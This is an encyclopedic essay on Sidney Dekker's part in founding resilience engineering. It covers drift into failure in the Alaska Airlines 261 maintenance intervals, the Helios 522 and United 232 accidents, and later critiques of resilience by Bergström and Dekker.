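# Sidney Dekker and resilience engineering

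## The 2004 symposium and Dekker's chapter in the 2006 book

Sidney Dekker is a safety researcher best known for his work on human error and accidents in aviation and medicine. In 2004 he worked at the Linköping Institute of Technology in Sweden. He later became a professor at Lund University, flew Boeing 737s as a first officer for two Danish airlines, and then moved to Griffith University in Brisbane, Australia. He was one of the founders of resilience engineering, the study of how organizations build, keep and lose the ability to go on working safely under changing and unexpected conditions. The field's central concept is adaptive capacity, the ability of people or an organization to adjust when conditions depart from the plan. Since 2012 Dekker has also promoted his own programme, Safety Differently, which treats workers as a source of solutions and opposes excessive safety bureaucracy.

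Resilience engineering began with a small symposium in 2004 and a book of its papers in 2006. Dekker's formal role in both was modest. He wrote one of the book's 21 chapters and used it mostly to record what other people had said.

### Safety research before 2004

Most safety work started from things that had already gone wrong. After an accident, investigators looked for causes, and the organization removed the cause or added a barrier against it. Between accidents, safety departments counted errors, violations and minor incidents, assuming that fewer of these would mean fewer disasters. In the *Prologue* to the 2006 book, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call these efforts "dominated by hindsight", and they find this more surprising in researchers than in practitioners, who have to respond to recent accidents. Hollnagel later called this outlook, in which safety means that few things go wrong,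 Safety-I. His alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions.

In the opening chapter of *Resilience Engineering* (2006), Hollnagel criticizes the two accident models that dominated earlier work. In H. W. Heinrich's 1931 domino model, an accident is the end of a line of causes, so one prevents it by removing a domino or spacing the dominoes further apart. In James Reason's more complicated Swiss cheese model of 1990, unsafe acts by front-line staff combine with older weaknesses in the organization's defenses, which Reason pictured as holes in slices of cheese. Reason's model widened the search for causes from the sharp end (the people who operate a hazardous process directly) to the blunt end (the managers, designers and regulators who shape their conditions). Hollnagel objects that in both models an accident still results from the failure of some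 component, whether a person or a barrier. He thinks that is good enough for explaining small accidents, but that major ones usually happen when many factors coincide, some of them with no apparent prior connection, which a diagram of links between parts cannot represent.

Researchers on high reliability organizations had already been studying success since the 1980s. They looked at places that run hazardous operations with few accidents, most famously the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. They found constant retraining, backups for equipment and people, and officers who negotiated plans with one another instead of simply issuing them.

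### The symposium and the book

The first Resilience Engineering Symposium met in Söderköping, Sweden, from 25 to 29 October 2004, according to Hollnagel, Rigaud and Besnard's *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium* (2011). Fourteen senior researchers took part. The Swedish civil aviation authority and the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate sponsored the meeting, according to Andy Evans's *Resilience Engineering: A Review* (2006), a set of slides for a Royal Aeronautical Society group. Aviation and nuclear power have few accidents to learn from, so it makes some sense that their regulators would pay for a different approach.

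In their call for the meeting, the organizers distinguished resilience from reliability. They wrote that a system needed not only an "acceptably low" probability of failure but also the ability to recover from irregular variations, disruptions and worsening working conditions. Christopher Nemeth quotes the call in *Resilience Engineering Perspectives, Volume 2* (2009) and illustrates it with hospitals. Healthcare never stands down to deal with a serious safety problem, as the military can. Hospitals run at or near capacity and have little room for the spare staff and intensive training that aircraft carriers depend on, so when patients surge into an emergency department, the doctors and nurses have to reorganize with what they have.

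Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics and astronautics, edited the resulting book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006). Dekker wrote chapter 7, "Resilience Engineering: Chronicling the Emergence of Confused Consensus", the last chapter in the first of the book's three parts. The first part covers concepts, the second covers cases such as NASA, railways and healthcare, and the third covers how an organization might put resilience engineering into practice.

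Later writers usually take Hollnagel's definition of resilience from the book. He defines it as an organization's "intrinsic ability" to "maintain or regain a dynamically stable state", so that it can carry on after a major mishap or under continuous stress. The words "dynamically stable" are important because a complex organization has to keep adjusting while keeping the adjustments under control. It has to adjust because nobody can write a procedure for every situation. Hollnagel describes the control as damping, an engineering term for the progressive reduction of a swing or deviation. He writes that "failure is the flip side of success" because people succeed by making approximate adjustments with limited time and information, and occasionally fail by doing the same thing.

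Hollnagel has since moved away from this wording. In *Resilience Engineering*, a page on his website, he says that the 2006 definition contrasted stable functioning with breakdown and covered only threats and stress. By 2010 he was defining resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after changes and disturbances in order to sustain required operations under both expected and unexpected conditions.

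### What Dekker recorded in chapter 7

In *Resilience Engineering*, Dekker describes his chapter as an attempt to capture the exchange of ideas at Söderköping, and says he extracted the themes that "seemed to animate" the discussions. The chapter does not offer a theory of resilience and is closer to a record of the discussions than a statement of his own views, although he chose and arranged the themes.

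One theme was anticipation. The participants wanted organizations to get smarter at reporting the next adverse event rather than the last one, and so to better manage the processes by which they decide how to control risk. This is difficult because a report about the next event would have to pick out something that still looks fine, whereas an ordinary incident report describes something that has happened and that somebody recognized as abnormal.

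They also wanted to detect drift into failure before a breakdown. Drift into failure is Dekker's name for a slow slide toward an accident through small adjustments that each look normal and reasonable at the time. The group had learned from large accidents that what an organization considers normal is highly negotiable, which makes drift hard to catch by looking for departures from the norm. Dekker wrote that there was no operational model of drift. The participants could describe it after an accident, but they had no procedure a manager could use during normal operations to measure how far the organization had slid.

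Participants also discussed the gap between work-as-imagined, which is work as procedures and managers describe it, and work-as-done, which is work as people actually carry it out. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, credits Dekker's chapter with describing the role these terms played in the first discussions, though he traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. He explains that the gap persists because someone at the blunt end, who plans other people's work for another time and place, gets little feedback and often works from information that is late or out of date. Someone who plans their own day, by contrast, quickly notices when the plan fails and changes it.

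Dekker writes in his opening paragraph that the ideas in this discussion seemed to be moving toward "a type of confused consensus" on resilience engineering, and sometimes toward a shared understanding of what it was not. The phrase "confused consensus" is in the title of this founding chapter, so it does not reflect a later change of heart. Dekker published separate doubts with Johan Bergström years later.

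The contributors agreed fairly well on what they disliked, which was hindsight, error counts and the search for the broken component, but they had not settled what resilience was. John Wreathall, in *Properties of Resilient Organizations*, a later chapter of the same book, says that formal definitions "have yet to be developed", offers one very close to Hollnagel's, and adds that others are equally valid. Andrew Hale and Tom Heijer asked in the title of their chapter on railways whether resilience was really necessary. Evans, an early reader, thought the book "does not really articulate a solution", but valued it for pultogether lines of academic thinking that had emerged independently. The reviewer for the newsletter of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose review the publisher prints with *Resilience Engineering*, hesitated to accept Woods's view that the work was already a paradigm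 shift, and praised it as a contribution to the understanding of high reliability organizations, the school from which the organizers had tried to distinguish themselves.

### Drift into failure and the 2004 paper

Dekker himself contributed the idea of drift. He had set it out in *Why we need new accident models* (2004), a paper on aviation safety, where he calls drift the greatest residual risk in systems that are already safe. He criticizes what he calls the structuralist vocabulary of trajectories, triggering events, layers of defense with holes in them, and even "blunt versus sharp ends". He accepts that these terms describe the wreckage well, since an investigator can always find the holes afterward. But he argues that they refer to deficiencies that already exist and leave out the process that produced them.

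His main case is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific off California in 2000. The angle of the MD-80's horizontal tail depends on a nut that travels up and down a long screw, the jackscrew, under a load of about 5,000 pounds. Without enough grease, the nut's thread wears away. On flight 261 the thread failed, and the crew could no longer control the aircraft. Dekker follows two maintenance intervals over three decades instead of treating the crash as the simple case of part failure from bad maintenance that it appears to be. One interval is how often mechanics greased the assembly. The other is how often they measured the play between nut and screw, which shows how worn the thread is.

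| | Greasing, flight hours between jobs | Wear check, flight hours between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300 to 350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

The greasing interval grew more than eightfold, but no step after 1985 lengthened it by more than about 60 percent. The flight hours between wear checks could grow without any decision, because from 1988 the check was scheduled by calendar months with no limit on flight hours. It was due every 26 months at first and every 30 from 1996. Dekker's figures work out to roughly 246 flight hours a month under the earlier schedule and 318 under the later one. About two thirds of the final increase in hours between checks therefore came from the aircraft flying more, and a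 third from the four months that the airline added.

Dekker attributes this kind of movement to an imbalance in feedback. An organization has to stay safe and stay in business, and the two goals conflict. When it extends an interval, it sees the saving in time and money at once, but the loss of safety margin is nearly invisible because the aircraft keeps landing. Each safe landing seems to confirm the new interval, which becomes the baseline for the next extension. Nobody in this account is reckless. Committees of manufacturers, operators and regulators produced the maintenance guidance, and the regulator concurred with the changes to the wear checks.

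Dekker models drift using Leveson's work on control. Each level of an organization sets limits on the level below it and relies on information from that level to know whether the limits hold. Drift is the gradual loosening of those limits. In the MD-80 case the information barely existed, because nobody required technicians to record the wear they measured and the manufacturer had shown no interest in the numbers. At the accident aircraft's last wear check, in 1997, the play was exactly 0.040 inch, the maximum the rules allowed. The facility had no replacement parts in stock. Six days and several shift changes later, after a second, more favorable measurement, the airline put the aircraft back into service with the same parts.

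This is also why Dekker doubted that more incident reporting would help. Mechanics greased the jackscrew at night, sometimes in the rain, from the basket of a lift truck, working through access panels that barely fit one hand. The man who did the last job on the accident aircraft had started wearing a head lamp. None of this appeared in incident reports, because it was routine. Dekker concludes that in very safe systems, accidents come from normal work rather than from a series of earlier incidents. This helps explain the call at Söderköping for smarter reporting of the next event.

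The case does not fit the thesis perfectly. Dekker writes that "no rules were violated, no laws broken" when the interval between wear checks was extended. But even the longest approved lubrication interval should have left the jackscrew properly greased. When it was recovered, it showed no sign of adequate grease from the previous lubrication, and it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without any. A traditional investigator could reasonably call that a maintenance failure. Drift explains why so little margin was left when the failure happened, and why the working conditions made it likely.

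Dekker's claim that all open systems are "continually adrift inside their safety envelopes" raises a deeper difficulty. If it is right, finding drift behind a crash does not distinguish the airline that crashed from the many that drifted without crashing. Telling them apart in advance would require the operational model that the Söderköping group lacked. Dekker was still working on the problem in 2013, when he and Pruchnicki, in *Drifting into failure*, compared what high reliability research, control theory and resilience engineering could each explain about the gradual erosion of safety margins.

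At the end of the 2004 paper, Dekker describes resilience as a capability, "not a property". It is the capability to recognize the boundaries of safe operation, to steer back from them in a controlled way, and to recover if control is lost. In a chapter published two years later, Wreathall calls resilience a property of the organization. The difference may be only one of wording, but "confused consensus" covered differences of this kind.

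### The Perspectives volumes

Dekker's role grew after the first book. A second symposium met at Juan-les-Pins, France, in November 2006, and its papers became the basis of *Resilience Engineering Perspectives, Volume 1: Remaining Sensitive to the Possibility of Failure* (2008), which Hollnagel, Nemeth and Dekker edited. The last six of its 20 chapters all use the report on one serious medical accident to show what the approach adds to a case. Dekker also co-wrote the chapter *Crew resilience and simulator training in aviation*.

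The same three editors produced *Resilience Engineering Perspectives, Volume 2* (2009), subtitled *Preparation and Restoration*. It was the first volume in the series that did not originate in a symposium, and it added writers on public policy and organization studies. It covers what organizations do before a crisis and how they recover afterward. Dekker and Nijhof contributed *Restoration through preparation, is it possible?*, which analyzes a single low-probability, high-consequence event.

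## Dekker's case for safety as a capacity to adapt

Dekker's argument begins by questioning the role of procedures in safety. In most hazardous industries, managers treat a procedure as the safest way to do a job and expect work to be safe if people know and follow the procedures. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) gives several reasons to doubt this.

People depart from procedures all the time, and mostly nothing happens. An investigator who finds violations before a crash has learned little unless somebody has also counted the violations before safe flights. Real work also has to meet several goals with limited resources. When workers in a labor dispute "work to rule", following every rule exactly, the job stops getting done. Aircraft mechanics may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with many faults, parked far from the right tools. Their supervisors take a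 signature on the paperwork to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite these constraints. Following a rule can even be fatal, as in the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in the United States, where the firefighters who died were the ones who stuck to the rule about carrying their tools everywhere.

Dekker accepts that procedures can play an important part in safe work, but he argues that no procedure can specify every circumstance in which it applies, so somebody has to judge whether and how to use it. Training has the same limit, because an instructor cannot rehearse a problem that nobody has imagined. He has kept to this view. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" to describe solutions that make a problem worse, and they include the field's reliance on training, procedures, design and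 automation among them.

People close the gap by adapting, which usually works. But Dekker describes a double bind in which people can fail either by sticking to a procedure when the situation calls for something else or by departing from it and getting it wrong. His example is the Swissair airliner that crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after smoke appeared in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early, while the captain wanted to work through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. Dekker takes this account from a *Wall Street Journal* article published less than five months after the crash. The account illustrates the dilemma well but does not show that the co-pilot's plan would have worked.

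Stricter enforcement does not remove the double bind. Dekker draws here on signal detection theory, which studies how people decide whether a faint signal is present. Someone who demands more evidence before responding raises fewer false alarms but misses more real signals. Similarly, a crew under pressure to comply will wait longer before departing from a checklist, so it will make fewer bad adaptations but more often fail to adapt in time. Loosening the rules has the reverse effect. Only better judgment about when and how to adapt can reduce both kinds of failure.

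Dekker distrusts a low accident count. If the same sort of adjustment produces both everyday success and the occasional disaster, a run of good results does not show that people's judgment is good, because that judgment may not have been tested yet. He concludes that managers and inspectors should look for the ability to adapt itself.

### Helios 522

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways took off from Larnaca for Prague via Athens, and its cabin failed to pressurize. Dekker (2006) used the accident to make his case in *Past the edge of chaos*, before the official investigation had finished. He relied on press accounts and made his conclusions conditional on their accuracy.

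In his account, a warning horn sounded after take-off, but it was easy to misread because the same horn sounds on the ground when pilots have not set the aircraft up correctly for take-off. At 14,000 feet the oxygen masks dropped in the cabin, a caution light came on in the cockpit, and another alarm warned of too little cooling air for the electronics. The German captain and the Cypriot co-pilot, already short of oxygen, shared too little English to work out an unfamiliar problem together. They called the airline's maintenance base, where staff told them which circuit breaker would silence the new alarm. The captain left his seat to look for it and passed out on the floor, and the co-pilot passed out at the controls. The autopilot flew on to Athens and circled until the fuel ran low. All 121 people on board died.

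Both pilots held the required licenses and had passed their English tests. The aircraft was certified, and an approved organization maintained it. An inspector checking these items one by one would have passed them all. Dekker, following Leveson, points out that this kind of inspection assumes that the parts work more or less independently, fit together in a simple way, and do not interact unexpectedly. The English test shows the weakness of those assumptions. It established that each pilot could use the standard phrases of aviation English. During the climb, however, the two pilots had to solve a strange problem together with alarms sounding, and testing them one at a time could not show whether they were able to do that.

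If the language test was too easy, as a quality manager could argue, a harder one may well fix that problem within the existing system. But Dekker expects the next accident to involve a different combination of parts, so inspectors who tighten one specification after another will always be responding to the last accident.

The official findings fit Dekker's argument less well. Greek investigators reported in October 2006 that somebody had left the pressurization switch in its manual position before the flight, according to the broadcaster VOA (2006). FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report* lists the first direct cause as the pilots' failure to notice this during the pre-flight procedure and two later checklists. The older accident models describe this kind of failure rather well, since one switch was in the wrong position and three existing checks should have caught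 it. Dekker's paper mentions only "anomalies" in the pressurization system. He writes that any complex accident supports several competing stories, none with a special claim to the truth. Thatupholds his reading as one of several, but it also makes Helios weak evidence against someone who prefers the story about the switch.

His contrasting case, United Airlines flight 232, is stronger. In 1989 an engine on the DC-10 broke apart and cut all the hydraulic lines, so the pilots could no longer move the control surfaces. They worked out how to steer with the thrust of the two remaining engines, which no specification covered, and reached Sioux City, Iowa, where more than 60 percent of the people on board survived.

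### What to examine instead

Regulators had by then begun to inspect airlines' safety management systems instead of individual parts. Dekker approved, but asked what an inspector should base a judgment of resilience on. He offered eight questions, drawn partly from the investigation of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. *From threat and error management (TEM) to resilience* (2006), which Dekker wrote with Johan Lundström, gives seven questions for flight crews, and the two lists mostly overlap.

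| Subject | Question about an organization | Question about a flight crew |
|---|---|---|
| Past success | Do people take it as proof that hazards are absent? | Does the crew assume that what worked before will work again? |
| Discussion of risk | Does it continue when everything looks safe? | Does it continue when everything looks safe? |
| Failures elsewhere | Do people dismiss them because the details differ? | Does the crew dismiss them because the details differ? |
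| Problem-solving | Do departments and contractors each hold one piece, so that nobody sees the whole? | Does each pilot hold one piece, so that nobody sees the whole? |
| Fresh perspectives | Do people with other backgrounds take part? | Is the crew open to a new view of a problem? |
| Dissent | Does someone have the authority and resources to challenge accepted views of risk? | Has the crew prepared for the junior pilot to take over? |
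| Safety checks | Do people examine the assumptions behind their own checks? | |
| Work-as-imagined and work-as-done | How far apart are they? | |
| Sacrifices | | Will the crew accept a small loss for a larger margin, such as leaving the take-off queue for more de-icing fluid? |

Threat and error management, which had recently become part of pilot licensing, trains crews to deal with hazards from outside the cockpit and with their own mistakes. Dekker and Lundström think it is useless to score a crew by the number of threats and errors it managed. A good outcome can follow a bad decision, and pilots disagree about what counts as a threat, so an instructor learns more from how the crew discusses risk.

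They also distinguish technical from normative failures, following Charles Bosk's work on surgeons. In a technical failure, someone does the job conscientiously but lacks the skill, like a student who makes a rough landing. Instructors forgive this as long as the mistakes become rarer and the student is willing to learn. In a normative failure, someone does not meet the obligations of the role. One captain told the crew to call if anything happened during the captain's rest break. When a mechanical problem came up, the first officer was comfortable with how he had handled it, but the captain was furious that nobody had called. A chief pilot had the opposite complaint, about first officers who watch a captain fly an unstable approach and do not take over.

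So a first officer can fail by acting alone or by not acting, which is the double bind again. Dekker and Lundström suggest settling some of this before the approach, by having the crew agree that taking over is acceptable and that they can sort out any disagreement on the ground. This seems sensible, but the paper's evidence is a few quotations from instructors and captains, and they did not test whether crews that do well on the indicators handle surprises better. They also write that there is "no good excuse" for a normative failure, a surprisingly moral tone given Dekker's objections to blame. He later had doubts about resilience as a standard for judging people.

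### The audit of a chemical company

*Learning From Organizational Incidents* (Huber, van Wijgerden and colleagues, 2008), which Dekker co-wrote, describes how a team tried the approach in May 2007 at a chemical manufacturer with more than 300 employees and over a dozen plants on one European site. The company had had almost no recent incidents, and its safety manager wanted an outside opinion. Seven researchers spent four days on field studies and interviews, speaking to 28 operators and 21 managers.

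The interviews covered six topics, with at least four questions on each. The interviewers assessed top-level commitment by asking whether people thought their boss appreciated their work. For just culture, they asked whether people felt comfortable reporting safety problems to the boss, and for learning culture, whether the company kept discussing risk. They also asked about awareness of the company's main safety concerns and preparedness for upcoming problems. For flexibility, they asked whether people had slack resources for sudden trouble.

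People at all levels said that safety came first, but many then described practices that conflicted with this. Operators had to check a process every 15 minutes and fill in a report if they checked after 16. An operator running two production lines could not always check on time, and said that people usually wrote down that they had. Most operators considered acid in the eyes or a skin burn minor and usually did not report it. The fire alarm went off about once a month because of steam leaks, and nobody left the building. The site had about 400 general procedures, and each plant had another 10 to 30. Some operators worked 16-hour shifts for days in a row. After an accident in another plant, employees might get an email or a notice on the intranet, usually without the cause.

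Huber and colleagues found things that the company's incident reports had missed, and concluded that it was poorly equipped for future risks. But they had no comparison site, reported no second visit, and did not measure any outcome, such as the number of accidents before and after a change. The audit therefore cannot show that companies that do well on the six topics have fewer accidents, or that improving on those topics would prevent accidents. Detecting a drop in accidents would take years at a site with so few recorded incidents. The lack of field studies is also a main complaint in *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a critique of resilience engineering and related theories.

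### Good injury records before fatal accidents

Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, make the general case against judging safety by injury counts. In many industries the injury rate has stopped falling, and companies with excellent injury figures still have disasters. The Macondo oil well blew out in 2010, killing 11 people, after six years supposedly free of incidents and injuries. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 at BP's Texas City refinery, where the company had also reported good safety performance. The paper also cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, which found more deaths where reported incident rates were lower (a correlation of −0.82).

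They explain this partly by incentives. When bonuses, promotions and contracts depend on a low injury rate, people have reasons not to report injuries. The US Government Accountability Office found that some experts thought rewards for low rates discouraged reporting, but it found little research on the question. The most extreme practice that Dekker and Pitzer mention is flying the bodies of dead workers to another country. Senior managers then see low numbers and believe they have risk under control.

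Dekker and Pitzer's list of disasters has a weakness that Dekker himself criticized in 2003, when he objected to finding violations before accidents without looking at safe operations. The list includes companies that had good numbers before a disaster but omits those that had good numbers and no disaster. The Finnish correlation does not depend on selecting disasters this way, although it cannot show on its own that hidden injuries caused the pattern.

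Dekker and Pitzer also combine two claims that call for different remedies. If companies hide injuries, honest reporting would make the numbers more useful. The chemical company's unreported burns fit this claim. If major accidents grow out of normal work, as Dekker argued about Alaska Airlines, even honest reporting would not reveal the danger. Dekker and Pitzer accept that the value of existing safety practices depends on how safe an industry already is and on the type of accident. For instance, the pre-surgery checklist has improved patient safety partly because staff use it at a relatively calm and stable moment.

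### Safety Differently and the safety professional

Safety Differently turned this argument into advice for managers. *Employees* (Dekker, 2014) asks them to treat workers as "a solution to harness rather than a problem to control", and to look for positive capacities as well as counting bad events. Dekker's examples are the capacity to question continued success, to say no under acute production pressure, and to bring in fresh perspectives and listen to people lower down. All of these closely resemble questions he wrote for airlines and flight crews in 2006.

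Dekker now criticizes bureaucracy. He cites A. S. Townsend's count, in which the number of safety statutes doubled between 1974 and 2008 while the regulations that interpret them grew a hundredfold. An Australian wildlife surveyor had to wear a hard hat, long sleeves and steel-capped boots in treeless fields, where the protective equipment could cause heat stroke. But Dekker also credits regulation and standardization with large safety gains in the 20th century, and recommends a balance between bureaucratic control and control by workers. Because his case relies so heavily on expertise, it needs his caveat that experts are sometimes wrong and that exceptional skill often goes with taking greater risks.

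All this left safety managers with a practical problem, because most of them spend their time writing procedures, checking compliance and investigating accidents. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) try to describe a different job. David Provan wrote the paper as a PhD candidate supervised by Dekker and Andrew Rae, as Rae explains on the podcast The Safety of Work. The paper contrasts "centralized control", in which an organization plans and then makes people conform, with "guided adaptability", in which it plans and then revises the plan.

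Under guided adaptability, safety staff watch everyday work, carry information between departments, and move people or equipment to teams that are running short. They help managers give up some production when safety margins look thin, and celebrate decisions such as including the cost of safety in a bid, even when the company loses the contract as a result. The rules stay in place, and Provan and colleagues write that guided adaptability builds on centralized control, though readers have often mistaken resilience engineering for its opposite. They call their description of the new role "tentative" because it rests on their own interpretation of current theory. They also found no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve safety outcomes in their existing role, so there is little outcome data to support either version of the job.

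### Telling useful adaptation from drift

In 1987 Alaska Airlines extended the greasing interval for the jackscrew to 1,000 flight hours. Two years later the crew of United 232 steered with their engines. The airline and the crew each departed from the original plan in response to the conditions they faced, for reasons that made sense at the time. If adaptation both creates safety and causes drift, it is hard to see how anyone could have told which it was doing in either case before the outcome was known.

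"But adaptation can mean drift," Dekker wrote as early as the 2004 paper on accident models, "and drift can mean breakdown." He added that being inside a system can make it all but impossible to see the whole of it. This is a serious problem for the theory, because if people can call an adaptation "resilience" or "drift" only once they know how it ended, they are relying on the hindsight that the field's founders wanted to get away from.

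Dekker's first answer was to watch the gap between procedures and practice, and to train people's judgment about adapting. In 2003 he admitted that how to do this training "remains elusive". The best example he could offer was "controlled shedding", in which an airline decides in advance which tasks pilots should drop when they are overloaded. That should help, but only in situations the airline can foresee at least in outline.

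The questions from *Past the edge of chaos* assess more broadly how well an organization monitors its own adaptations, but they don't determine whether any particular adaptation is safe. Alaska Airlines might have done well on some of them, given the years of committee work behind its maintenance schedule. It would have done badly on the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. But Dekker and Pitzer say that every organization has this gap, so an inspector would also have found it at many airlines that never crashed.

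Formal review is another possibility. Huber and colleagues recommended that the chemical company have a team check that each change to a procedure was safe before anyone made it. This is concrete and probably useful, but it is a traditional form of control, and review by the regulator did not prevent the longer intervals between wear checks at Alaska Airlines. Provan and colleagues have safety professionals decide which adaptations to support and which to discourage. They warn that these professionals will have to act on less definite information than an incident provides, but they do not give a rule for deciding.

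In the Alaska case, comparing each new interval with the manufacturer's original advice, and not just with the previous interval, would have shown how far the airline had moved. Keeping the wear measurements would have shown how that change was affecting the thread. People can correct an adaptation more easily when they find out quickly whether it works, or when they can measure the margin directly. The United crew could see almost at once whether a change in thrust turned the aircraft, whereas the jackscrew took years to fail. Many of the capacities that interest Dekker can't be measured directly, including two pilots' ability to solve a problem in a shared second language.

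## Dekker's doubts about resilience engineering

In 2006 Dekker recorded a "confused consensus" about what resilience was. From 2014 his published doubts were about what happens to workers when researchers and managers take up the idea. He developed these doubts with Johan Bergström, a safety researcher at Lund University. It is hard to say how much of the argument is Dekker's own, because Bergström is the first author of both their joint texts on the subject and also wrote about it without Dekker.

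### Bergström and Dekker in 2014

*Bridging the Macro and the Micro by Considering the Meso* (Bergström and Dekker, 2014) compares how researchers in health, safety, public policy and ecology use the word "resilience". In the title, "micro" means the individual, "meso" the organization and "macro" society.

Dekker's doubts start from complexity theory, in which resilience emerges from the interactions between a system's parts. Nobody can therefore find it by examining the parts one at a time. People in the system act on local information and cannot know the full effects of what they do. Each person "controls little, but influences everything". The system also has no natural boundary, so wherever researchers draw one, they leave out something that affects the system.

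Bergström and Dekker's best illustration comes from maternity care, which they had both studied. A midwife manages a normal birth alone. If something goes wrong, the midwife calls a doctor, and the birth may end in an emergency Caesarean section. How well the ward copes depends partly on that call, which they treat as a social event involving power relations, professional identity and accountability. For example, a midwife who expects the doctor to be annoyed might call too late, and a test of clinical skill would not reveal this.

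Bergström and Dekker write that resilience engineers agree in theory that resilience belongs to the organization as a whole, but that their empirical studies mostly look at individual operators, either their actions or their skills. Some studies just move the focus from operators to managers. Bergström and Dekker support this with several citations but do not count the studies on each side.

Bergström and Dekker also report a political criticism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the 2004 tsunami and Hurricane Katrina, governments in the United States, Britain and Australia adopted strategies for making society resilient. Political scientists objected that such policies make individuals responsible for society's resilience, and called this neoliberal. Bergström and Dekker quote the head of the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency, which funded their research. The agency head and a co-author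 had written that "shrinking national budgets" ruled out spending huge sums on preventing particular scenarios, and that leaders had to motivate people to invest in their own preparedness. Bergström and Dekker write that such statements "seem to legitimize the critique".

This criticism is aimed at national policy, so it does not automatically apply to an airline or a hospital. But Bergström and Dekker see a parallel, because nobody can be resilient without a threat, and researchers who study resilient organizations take the danger of the work as their starting point. They write that the field had "yet to hold a critical discussion" about the ethics of doing this. They proposed studying how teams coordinate and how organizations monitor conflicts between their goals, but admitted that the field still needed case studies in which such monitoring had succeeded.

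### The 2015 literature review

A year later, Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson (2015) reviewed the research on resilience in *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety*. Dekker was not an author, but Roel van Winsen worked at the Safety Science Innovation Lab that Dekker directed at Griffith University. The three researchers searched for journal papers from the 2004 symposium to the end of 2014 and found 86. They dropped 25 that used "resilience" only as a label or did not belong to safety science. Of the remaining 61, they classed 20 as conceptual and 41 as empirical.

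They asked why each paper said resilience was needed, how it defined resilience, and who was supposed to be resilient. The usual reason was that complex systems produce risks that nobody can fully foresee, although few papers defined complexity. Most papers described resilience as a capacity to adapt to or absorb disturbances, and took their definitions from a few writers, mainly Hollnagel and Woods.

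The papers differed most on who was supposed to be resilient. Of the empirical papers, 15 located resilience in front-line staff, 15 in teams or managers, and only six in the connections between levels of the organization. Eight were unclear. The conceptual papers focused less on individuals, but nine of them never made clear who or what was resilient. These figures add up to 63 papers instead of 61, so the authors may have counted some papers twice. The discrepancy is too small to change the main result that about two thirds of the empirical papers located resilience in particular people or groups.

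A more serious limitation is that the review excluded books and conference proceedings, including the field's founding volumes. The authors acknowledge that a vast amount of the field's research had appeared in these formats. The founding volumes probably contain more conceptual work, and if so, the review makes the field look more focused on individuals than it was.

The review's examples include some of Dekker's own work. In a 2013 paper on obstetrics, he, Bergström and two colleagues had presented the varied repertoires of front-line staff as an alternative to best-practice guidelines, and the review counts this as locating resilience at the sharp end. It finds a wider perspective in his paper with Pruchnicki on drift, but notes that the paper has no empirical data. It also lists the audit of the chemical company among the studies that treat resilience as a set of qualities an organization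 ought to have.

Bergström and colleagues end their review with three ethical questions. The first is whether resilience means that people thrive despite risk or because of it. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and interact in complex ways. Resilience engineers often cite Perrow on the danger but are much more optimistic than he was that people can manage it. Bergström and colleagues want these engineers to say how much risk they expect workers to accept, given this optimism, and which risks nobody should be asked to manage.

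The second question is whether resilience should be a basis for moral judgment. The example given is a paper in which Hollnagel and a colleague, Fujita, explained the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster as a failure of resilience and described the experts as overconfident and complacent. This is hard to reconcile with Hollnagel's own principle that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. If they do, "lack of resilience" explains an accident no better than "human error" did.

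Finally, they ask how far resilience is a trait of the individual. Here they worry most about how the field's assumptions combine. If a system is inherently dangerous and its safety depends on people adapting, the remaining risk falls "onto the backs of the individual".

Bergström later asked similar questions about public policy. In *An archaeology of societal resilience*, he questioned the transfer of responsibility for safety to citizens and asked whether talk of resilience only repackaged older ideas.

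### The three traps

Dekker's textbook *Foundations of Safety Science* (2019) covers a century of safety theories decade by decade. He and Bergström wrote chapter 11, on resilience engineering, and closed it with three analytical traps they wanted resilience scholars to avoid. Dekker alone wrote a summary of the book for Australian safety professionals, the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Global Concept* (2019), in which he calls the traps reductionist, moral and normative and says they are not unique to resilience engineering. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) briefly explain each trap in *Theoretical and Practical Reflections on a 20-Year Journey*, but credit only Dekker. The traps closely resemble the ethical questions of 2015, and the two earlier papers contain much of the reasoning needed to understand them.

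**The reductionist trap** is to look for a system's resilience in particular people or operations. One study in the 2015 review found that specialists in hospital diabetes care were a key source of resilience because they bridged gaps, anticipated problems and taught other staff. That may well be true, but a manager who reads it could conclude that the hospital needs better specialists, and not address what causes the gaps. Focusing on the specialists also hides how much they depend on everybody else, for example to call them in time.

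Praising workers' flexibility and then holding them answerable for safety is a moral trap. A worker who follows a procedure has some protection if things go wrong, because somebody else chose the procedure. When managers encourage workers to use their own judgment, they may remove that protection without giving the workers more staff, time or authority. After an accident, an investigator can then say that the workers did not adapt well enough.

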